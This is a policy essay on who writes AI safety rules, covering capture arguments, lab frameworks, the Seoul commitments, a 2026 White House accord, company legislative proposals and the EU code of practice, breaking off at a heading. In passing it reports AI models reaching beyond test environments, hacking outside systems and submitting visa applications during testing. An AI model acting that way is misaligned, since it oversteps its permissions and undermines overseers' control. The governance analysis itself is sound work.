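An accusation of capture sounds damning, which makes it useful to a company that wants no rules at all. The company can oppose a safety requirement in the name of small competitors and the public, without arguing that the requirement is unnecessary. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations in the AI debate that seem to serve the accuser's own interests. Their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

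Accusations of capture can also come from disappointment with a policy outcome. Yackee (2022) studied 41 regulations and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration, and argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* that the losers of a policy fight apply the term "capture" differently from the winners. She expected an organisation that failed to get its way to be more likely to call the process captured.

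Some people who make the argument have no such stake. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor, argues against new rules made specifically for AI, warning that companies such as Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. He also doubts that legislators can predict the technology, and he expects rules written for today's systems to become outdated and hard to change. He would rely mainly on the existing law of fraud, injury and contract, which courts can adapt case by case.

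Those objections are serious, but the argument from capture is weaker than it looks. Concentrated interests that can shape a rule can also block one, so the absence of a rule doesn't show that the outcome serves the public. Courts also tend to act after someone has been hurt, which makes them more useful against a chatbot's defamatory statement than against a mass-casualty attack.

An accuser's self-interest doesn't make the accusation false. A start-up that says a licence would ruin it may be right. The remedy it asks for reveals more than its self-interest does. In the licence example, a critic who wanted to protect small developers could ask the legislature to restore the public laboratory. Scrapping the licence altogether would cost the public $2 billion a year and also free the largest labs from complying.

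## What happened when AI companies wrote their own safety rules?

AI companies wrote their own safety rules while governments debated licences for frontier models. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The first seven promised rigorous security testing and public reports on their systems' capabilities and limitations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments are a Game Changer*. But they did not name any capability that would require a company to stop.

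Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

### How a framework works

In a framework, a company promises to add a particular safeguard if a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If the safeguard isn't ready, the company promises to pause training or hold back the release.

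Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic promised to pause whenever it could build stronger models before it could put the matching safeguards in place.

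OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards in place, every score had to be medium or below for OpenAI to release a model, and high or below for it to keep developing one.

These promises sometimes worked. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had not shown that the model crossed this threshold, but applied the level 3 safeguards anyway, including filters on dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. OpenAI's decision to slow the release of Astra in August 2026 also depended on whether the model had reached a critical level of cyber capability.

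But the company writes all three parts, and it can weaken the promise by changing any of them. Even a precise threshold can be lenient. In xAI's August 2025 framework, for example, one criterion for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies. Most policies include plans for internal and external oversight and for periodic updates. But the policies differ enough that two labs could run the same test on the same model and reach different conclusions.

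### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies from Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary as saying that, in extreme cases, the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The signatories included China's Zhipu AI, making this one of the few safety promises shared by Chinese and foreign companies.

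The AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) gave companies a lot of discretion. They had to assess risks before deploying a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". They also had to consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate, and each company chose its own thresholds.

The companies had until the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The results were mixed:

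- Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and South Korea's Naver had published theirs well ahead of time.
- Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the final weeks.
- xAI published a draft on 10 February. It applied only to future models that were not yet in development. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and published a final one in August.
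- Others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing by the deadline.

Most frontier companies met the deadline, at least formally. A voluntary pledge with a date and a public list of signatories seems to have been enough to get Meta and Amazon to produce a document, which neither had a month earlier.

It was harder to check whether companies followed their own safety rules. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, labelling the release experimental, but did not publish a report on its safety tests until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The dispute depended partly on whether the commitments applied to experimental releases, and the signatories had not appointed anyone to decide.

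### How the promises changed

A framework that never changed would soon be useless because AI develops quickly, which is also an argument for letting companies write the rules. Some revisions added protections, such as the threshold Google added in September 2025 for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

Other revisions gave the companies more freedom. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the areas its framework tracked, saying its other policies would cover it. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic may have had a good technical reason, since such people are very hard to stop. But it lowered the requirement just before having to meet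 it. If an outside body had written the standard, Anthropic would at least have had to explain its reasons to that body first.

The labs also made their promises depend on what their rivals did. In a footnote to the October 2024 revision of its rules, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. Google warned in February 2025 that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 version let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

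Each clause is sensible for a single company, because strict safeguards on its model protect fewer people if a dangerous model is already on the market. But when every lab has such a clause, the least careful lab can loosen the rules for all of them, and no lab can fix that by redrafting its own framework.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strongest safeguards are now in the second category. In exchange, the company promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, such as the one that disclosed Model 2.

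Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that month that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that the science of testing left some cases in which a lab could neither show that a model was dangerous nor rule it out. It added that governments had been slow to act, and that some safeguards for the most advanced models, such as security against the best-resourced states, were probably beyond any single company.

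The last of these is a real difficulty. A promise to meet a standard that nobody can meet alone is a promise to stop, and Anthropic thought that if it stopped, less careful developers would set the pace. The company had hoped in 2023 that its policy would encourage others to adopt similar ones, and for a while it did. It had also hoped that governments would turn such policies into law, which mostly hadn't happened. (California's SB 53 does make large developers follow the frameworks they publish, but they can still rewrite them.)

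Yet Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The pledge mattered only if a pause would set the company back, which happens mainly when rivals are close behind. Withdrawing the pledge when rivals are close therefore removes it in the main situation where it would have changed anything. Anthropic might still delay a model if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, but it would make both judgements itself.

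The most public criticism came on 18 November 2026, in a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

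The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done instead. Their number is little evidence of whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have made anyone safer. That depends on how rivals would have responded, which nobody knows. The charge of inconsistency is easier to assess, because Anthropic told the public for more than two years that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. People who trusted it for that reason, including some who chose to work there, could not hold it to its word, and it needed no regulator's permission to change the text.

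### Who drafted the White House accord

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, the US government adopted the companies' approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a page of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The accord is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

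The idea for the pledge came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that he talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president about a week before the signing. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before a White House lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told *Politico* that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

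The sources are anonymous, but two outlets reached them separately and their accounts agree. Zuckerberg had the power to draft the text, Huang and the officials advised him, and the other executives approved it by signing. Expertise doesn't explain the choice of Zuckerberg very well, since Meta was far behind on the scorecard that gave Anthropic and OpenAI As and Bs.

The companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies didn't sign.

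### Four layers of controls

Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
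2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The wording on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

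Parts of this improve on the labs' earlier promises. The controls apply during training, so they cover models that a company never releases. The board committee could matter most. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A committee that hears directly from the safety team can act on such a warning even when executives dismiss it, if its members are willing to overrule them.

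### The case for the accord

The administration argued that the companies had their own strong reasons to behave well. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that if something went wrong, "their companies are at stake", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He expected the companies to police each other. Johnson described the text as voluntary standards under which industry leaders would provide oversight and transparency. The vice president said that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

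The accord had some support from outside the government. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Speed is probably the best argument for letting companies write their own rules. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, and the signatories included rivals who disagree bitterly about safety. Congress would have needed far longer to pass even a weak law. Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord a start. A company that builds an internal team and a board committee now will find it easier to comply with a stricter law later. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, sounded more satisfied, saying the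 companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The administration also kept some pressure on the companies. In early October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force then told the labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

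### What the accord leaves out

None of the accord's four layers includes a capability threshold or a point at which a company must withhold a model. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which most of the same companies had signed two years earlier. A lab could find that its model helps people make weapons, report this to its board, and release the model without breaking the accord, as long as the board considered the problem fixed.

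The accord also states no consequences for a company that ignores it, which is the focus of The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. This makes it hard to see how the companies could police each other. A rival cannot see another lab's logs, and Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to be reasonably sure about its own. A lab that suspected a competitor might also hesitate to speak up for fear of inviting the same scrutiny.

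In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the pact lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He wrote this for the Brookings Institution, which discloses donations from Google, Amazon and Meta, so his criticism runs against the interests of some of its funders.

A company that broke its commitments might still face legal action. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, and Tech Policy Press argued that the records produced under the 2023 commitments could give the agency evidence for its oversight. The same reasoning would apply to the accord, and the FTC's chairman now helps to run the task force. But a company that commits to controls that work "as intended", and decides for itself what it intended, takes on much less legal risk than one that makes a specific promise.

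### Deadlines and minimum standards

The accord originally had no dates. The six companies agreed on some at a meeting with the task force on 3 December 2026, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
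| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the one about the board is only an aim.

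Oddly, each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee may then meet to review compliance on the day the standards take effect, before there is any compliance to review. Perhaps the companies will use the month to draft the standards with their auditors' help. That would bring in some outside expertise, but the auditors would later be checking rules they had helped write.

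The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls". "Internal" means that each company sets its own minimum, so there may be six minimums instead of the single industry-wide one that the word "minimum" suggests, and a company can choose one that it already meets.

When companies write their own safety standards, a company with a weak standard can do better in an audit than one with a stricter standard. Anthropic, which found the false tip in Philadelphia after 72 days, would have met a standard that required staff to read the logs of any test with live internet access every three months. An auditor would have confirmed that the control was working, even though the police would still have waited more than two months to hear about the tip. A lab that required a weekly check and missed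 one week in the year would catch most such incidents within days, but its auditor would have a failure to report.

A company that hires its own auditor can also avoid strict firms and replace one that causes trouble. Companies listed on American stock exchanges choose and pay their auditors too, but those auditors check the accounts against standards the company did not write, and a public body inspects the auditors' work. The accord provides neither, although the companies' regular meetings could eventually produce a common standard.

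Good auditors may also be hard to find in four weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists rapid growth in the number of capable auditors, and credible oversight of them, among the conditions for making audits work. It also recommends that audits examine a company's security, internal use of models and safety decisions, as well as individual systems. An audit that broad takes time, but the companies have set no date for finishing one, so a lab can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

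## What rules are the companies now asking governments to adopt?

The White House accord lets each company write its own minimum standards. But several of the companies that signed it had already asked for binding laws, and some want much more than the accord contains. Their proposals differ most on whether anyone outside a lab should be able to stop the lab from releasing a dangerous model.

As early as 2023, Microsoft proposed a new regulator that would license both AI models before deployment and the data centres used to train them, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Developers would also have had to give advance notice of large training runs. There was a good safety argument for licensing data centres, since inspectors can find them much more easily than software. But Microsoft is one of the few companies that own such data centres,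 and a start-up would have had to rent from a licence-holder. Congress never adopted the plan.

Three more detailed plans followed in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came first, on 2 June. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, and Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) the same month. Google wants a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), a private, federally supervised body similar to FINRA.

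| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards? | Labs write their own safety frameworks; an agency sets standards for evaluators | Labs write their own frameworks; CAISI sets standards for outside assessors | FARO, with industry representatives on its board; until then, each lab |
| Who tests? | The lab and an independent evaluator | The lab and CAISI | The lab; outside auditors check its procedures |
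| Who could stop a release? | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody outside the lab | Unclear; labs attest to their own compliance |
| Who pays? | Government or a shared industry fund supports evaluators | Congress funds CAISI; labs hire annual auditors | Industry funds FARO; labs hire auditors |
| What happens to state law? | It stands unless federal law is at least as strong | Federal law replaces it on frontier safety | The federal government leads on national security |

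### Who could stop a release?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with aeroplanes. He proposes that a government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, test each model. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

Anthropic's framework gives the agency four grounds for acting. It could act if a lab had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was biased or unqualified, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if the lab's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, bar the lab from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

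Anthropic also lists ways to limit this power. Under one option, the agency would have to sue and let a court decide. Under another, it could not act on its own assessment of risk. Suppose a lab and its evaluator both consider a model safe enough, but the agency's scientists think it could help someone start a pandemic. Under the second option, the agency could object that the evaluator was unqualified or rushed. If the evaluator was competent and had enough time, the release would go ahead, and a private evaluator would in practice have decided how much risk the public should bear.

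Anthropic has some reason to fear arbitrary orders. In June 2026 the US government told it to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. The company found the order so impractical that it switched the models off worldwide, according to The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI wants a larger CAISI but would give it no power to block releases. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique with the same title as OpenAI's plan, notes that the requirement is therefore only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases. A lab that wanted light scrutiny would benefit if Congress underfunded the agency.

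OpenAI's plan would still put some pressure on labs. A lab would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it responded, so if it released a model against CAISI's advice, anyone who later sued could use that record against it. OpenAI also rejects blanket protection from liability. But the plan leaves every release decision to the developer, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the safeguards.

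Google is less clear about whether FARO could hold back a particular model. Its proposal would let FARO enforce safety standards but does not spell out that power. Before releasing a materially new model, a lab would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published framework and applied appropriate standards.

Meta rejects review before release altogether. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg proposed that companies give the government technical staff and partly trained models during training. Pielemeier and colleagues report that he argued delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Officials would see a model earlier than under OpenAI's plan, which is an advantage, but they could not stop its release. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's own independent board would approve the safety criteria and review whether releases met them.

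Meta would gain more than most companies from this arrangement because it publishes the weights of some of its models. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a review before release is the last chance to catch a problem. Open weights have benefits too. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Fortune (2026) that shared access to AI helps people defend systems against hacking, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

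Seven weeks after the essay, Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord, which, like the essay, relies on a committee of each company's board. The accord also includes an outside auditor, which the essay had not mentioned. Zuckerberg may have changed his mind, or someone else may have asked for the auditor.

### From releases to training runs

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked for more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, describes in some detail:

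1. Risk assessment: labs would assess every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally.
2. Testing and auditing: an agency, or third parties that it licenses, would test models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
3. Embedded evaluators: they would check that a lab's safety practices work as described.
4. A speed limit: labs would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI faster and faster.
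5. Pacing the frontier: an agency would block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

The first two principles would cover models like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company used heavily but did not plan to release. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, which would put Anthropic near Microsoft's 2023 position.

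The leading lab reaches a capability threshold first, and its rivals can catch up while it waits. If Anthropic is ahead, as even some of its critics believe, this principle would put it at some disadvantage. It is less clear whether the speed limit would. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted only 14 days for itself, as Parekh notes in a companion post. That is understandable, because a wait that applies to everyone hurts a company much less than one it observes alone. Anthropic also said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have seen the plan as a threat to the business, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

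Amodei's choice of capability thresholds also affects chipmakers. In September he had suggested limiting the computing power that labs use for capabilities research instead. Parekh points out that such a cap would have directly reduced demand for chips, while capability thresholds do not. Nvidia therefore has reason to prefer the thresholds.

### Who writes the tests, and who pays?

Under Google's plan, FARO would use industry money to pay market-rate salaries, which would help it hire people who understand frontier models. It would draw its standards partly from industry best practice and from the Frontier Model Forum, and industry representatives would share the board with independent directors. Established labs would influence the standards at several stages, although a federal agency would have the final veto.

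Google would also protect companies during audits. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, companies could address the findings before the auditors finalised the report, and the final report would go to FARO in confidence. Each of these protections has a reason, such as keeping security details secret, but the public might never learn that a lab had done badly. Anthropic would let evaluators publish almost anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the lab behaved during the review.

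The plans also differ on which companies they cover. Anthropic's rules would apply only to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This spares small companies, but it also lets a company with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget train a model of any size without following these rules. Google's plan would require every company that has developed a frontier model to join FARO, whatever its income. That would include such a company, but a flat membership fee would hurt a start-up far more than Google.

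OpenAI wants taxpayers to fund CAISI, which would spare small developers the cost of the government's tests. But it also wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI were slow, established labs that already have testing partnerships might get government contracts while newcomers waited.

A company can also benefit from what a plan leaves out. Google wants a special regulator for frontier models and would rely mostly on existing or amended law for widely used products such as chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that by drawing this line, Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Many of Google's consumer products fall on the lightly regulated side. Still, mass-casualty weapons and misleading chatbots are different problems,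 and a regulator that is good at handling one may be bad at handling the other.

### State law

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism": states pass similar laws first, and Congress then adopts the common parts as a national standard. OpenAI would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, add a formal role for CAISI, and then have federal law override state laws on the same frontier risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says states should agree on three elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane warns states against managing national security risks or conducting highly technical reviews.

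A single national standard would save every lab money and spare small developers from having to follow several state laws. But states would lose the power to go further. A state could not create a regulator able to block releases, even though the federal tester could not block them either.

Anthropic wants state laws to stay in place unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says any override of them should be "surgical". In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agrees on both points, although Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate. These terms would expose Anthropic to more laws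 and more lawsuits, so they are hard to explain as an attempt by the company to protect itself.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the labs would agree on these limits and raise them only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

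They suggested perplexity as the metric, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better predictions give a lower number. A lab can calculate perplexity during training with little extra computation, even for a model it never releases.

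But perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Labs also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. A lab could also improve or worsen its score by choosing different training text.

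It is also unclear how to set the limit "relative to people". For years, language models have been better than people at guessing the next word, so the labs would have to link perplexity to human ability in some other way.

The leaders of two top labs gave different advice on the same day about how to slow AI down. Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run, while Altman and Brockman, as Parekh notes, name no government role and no enforcement. This disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants the labs to write the rules because they are the experts. Both companies have that expertise, but a legislature that asked only one of them would get only one of these answers. Each company also has a stake in which models a limit would cover. An independent evaluator with access to several labs' models could check how closely perplexity tracks dangerous abilities before anyone wrote it into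 a rule.

Even a good measure would not settle who sets the limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the companies' proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly, independent of both the labs and national governments, decide the pace.

### Safety coordination or a cartel?

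If rival labs agree to limit how fast they improve their products, they may break competition law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back output. Some companies therefore want an antitrust exemption, or something close to one, for coordination on safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In its June plan, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that labs can share threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents.

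Labs can warn each other about a new attack and still compete freely, but agreeing to limit the pace of development would restrict competition. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such language worries competition lawyers because customers could wait longer for better models and the leading companies could keep their lead. An exemption from competition law might therefore cover shared safety information but leave any limit on pace to a public agency.

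Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, thinks the large labs want permission to form a cartel. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* sets out his view that AI needs guardrails but that a few dominant companies should not define them for the world. He said much the same in The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026).

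Gomez gives the example of credit ratings, where the SEC gave three rating firms a special status in 1975 and never published criteria for how others could earn it. The firms earned fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to bonds backed by risky mortgages. Gomez also cites a 1985 European antitrust waiver. Carmakers lobbied for it on the grounds that cars were complex and safety-critical and that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

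The example of the rating firms is a fair reason to worry about any plan in which labs hire their own certified auditors, as they would under OpenAI's. Anthropic's framework addresses part of this problem by calling for published standards for evaluators and shared funding, and it suggests that the government assign highly rated evaluators to labs at random. OpenAI writes that rules should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Neither company fully answers Gomez's complaint about a joint speed limit, because even honest evaluators could end up enforcing an agreement that favors the market leaders.

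Cohere has its own interests. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the company signed a letter organised by Nvidia's Jensen Huang in support of open-weight models, and that Anthropic declined to sign it. Cohere also sells to banks and defence ministries, which might prefer a supplier that met a standard written by Cohere's larger rivals. Cohere could lose customers that way even if its size exempted it from the law.

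### Would the evaluators stay independent?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects specifically to Anthropic's plans. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require its competitors to do the testing and auditing it already does. Karpf wrote this in September, before Amodei proposed blocking training runs and the long waiting period in November. Those two measures go well beyond Anthropic's current practice, so the objection applies less to them.

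Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is harder to answer. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that would sit beside the company's staff, do similar work and eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money might come from the same funders who have invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop as auditor. Amodei had compared it to bank supervision, but Karpf replies that supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it.

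Anthropic agrees that the law should require evaluators, and its framework suggests a cooling-off period before they can take jobs at a lab. This makes the move less tempting, but it doesn't narrow the pay gap between evaluators and lab staff, and it might deter good people from becoming evaluators. Google's FARO could match the labs' salaries, but it would use the labs' money to do so.

Karpf also cites former FTC chair Lina Khan, who argues that the agency could already do much more to enforce existing rules and hold AI companies liable for harm. This would not require finding independent evaluators or waiting for Congress, though liability usually comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

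## What happened when Europe gave the drafting to independent experts?

In 2024 the European Union asked experts who did not work for frontier AI companies to write the rules. Its AI Act, in force since that August, puts duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. If a model could pose "systemic risks", such as serious effects on public security or fundamental rights, its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such risks for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

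Legislators stated these duties in general terms and left the detail to the code of practice.

### Thirteen unpaid chairs

In its *Call for expression of interest* (2024), the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, sought academics and other independent experts to chair four working groups. It accepted applications from 30 July to 25 August 2024. One group would cover transparency and copyright. The others would cover how companies assess systemic risks, how they reduce them, and how they organise themselves to do both.

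Applicants needed relevant expertise and could not have financial or other interests that might affect their impartiality. They had to declare direct and indirect interests, but the Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations of those it chose. The work was unpaid and would take time every week until April 2025.

The Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, whose biographies appear in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most famous researchers in AI, led the group on reducing risks. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led internal governance. Most of the others were academics or policy researchers. One vice-chair, Alexander Zacherl, had worked at DeepMind. He and another vice-chair,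 Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped build the UK government's AI Safety Institute.

The independent chairs drafted the code with advice from the labs and other participants, and the Commission and a board of national governments judged the result. The chairs' power was limited because the AI Office made the first proposal for the list of systemic risks, and the Commission could write common rules itself if the Office found the code inadequate.

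### The consultation and the workshops

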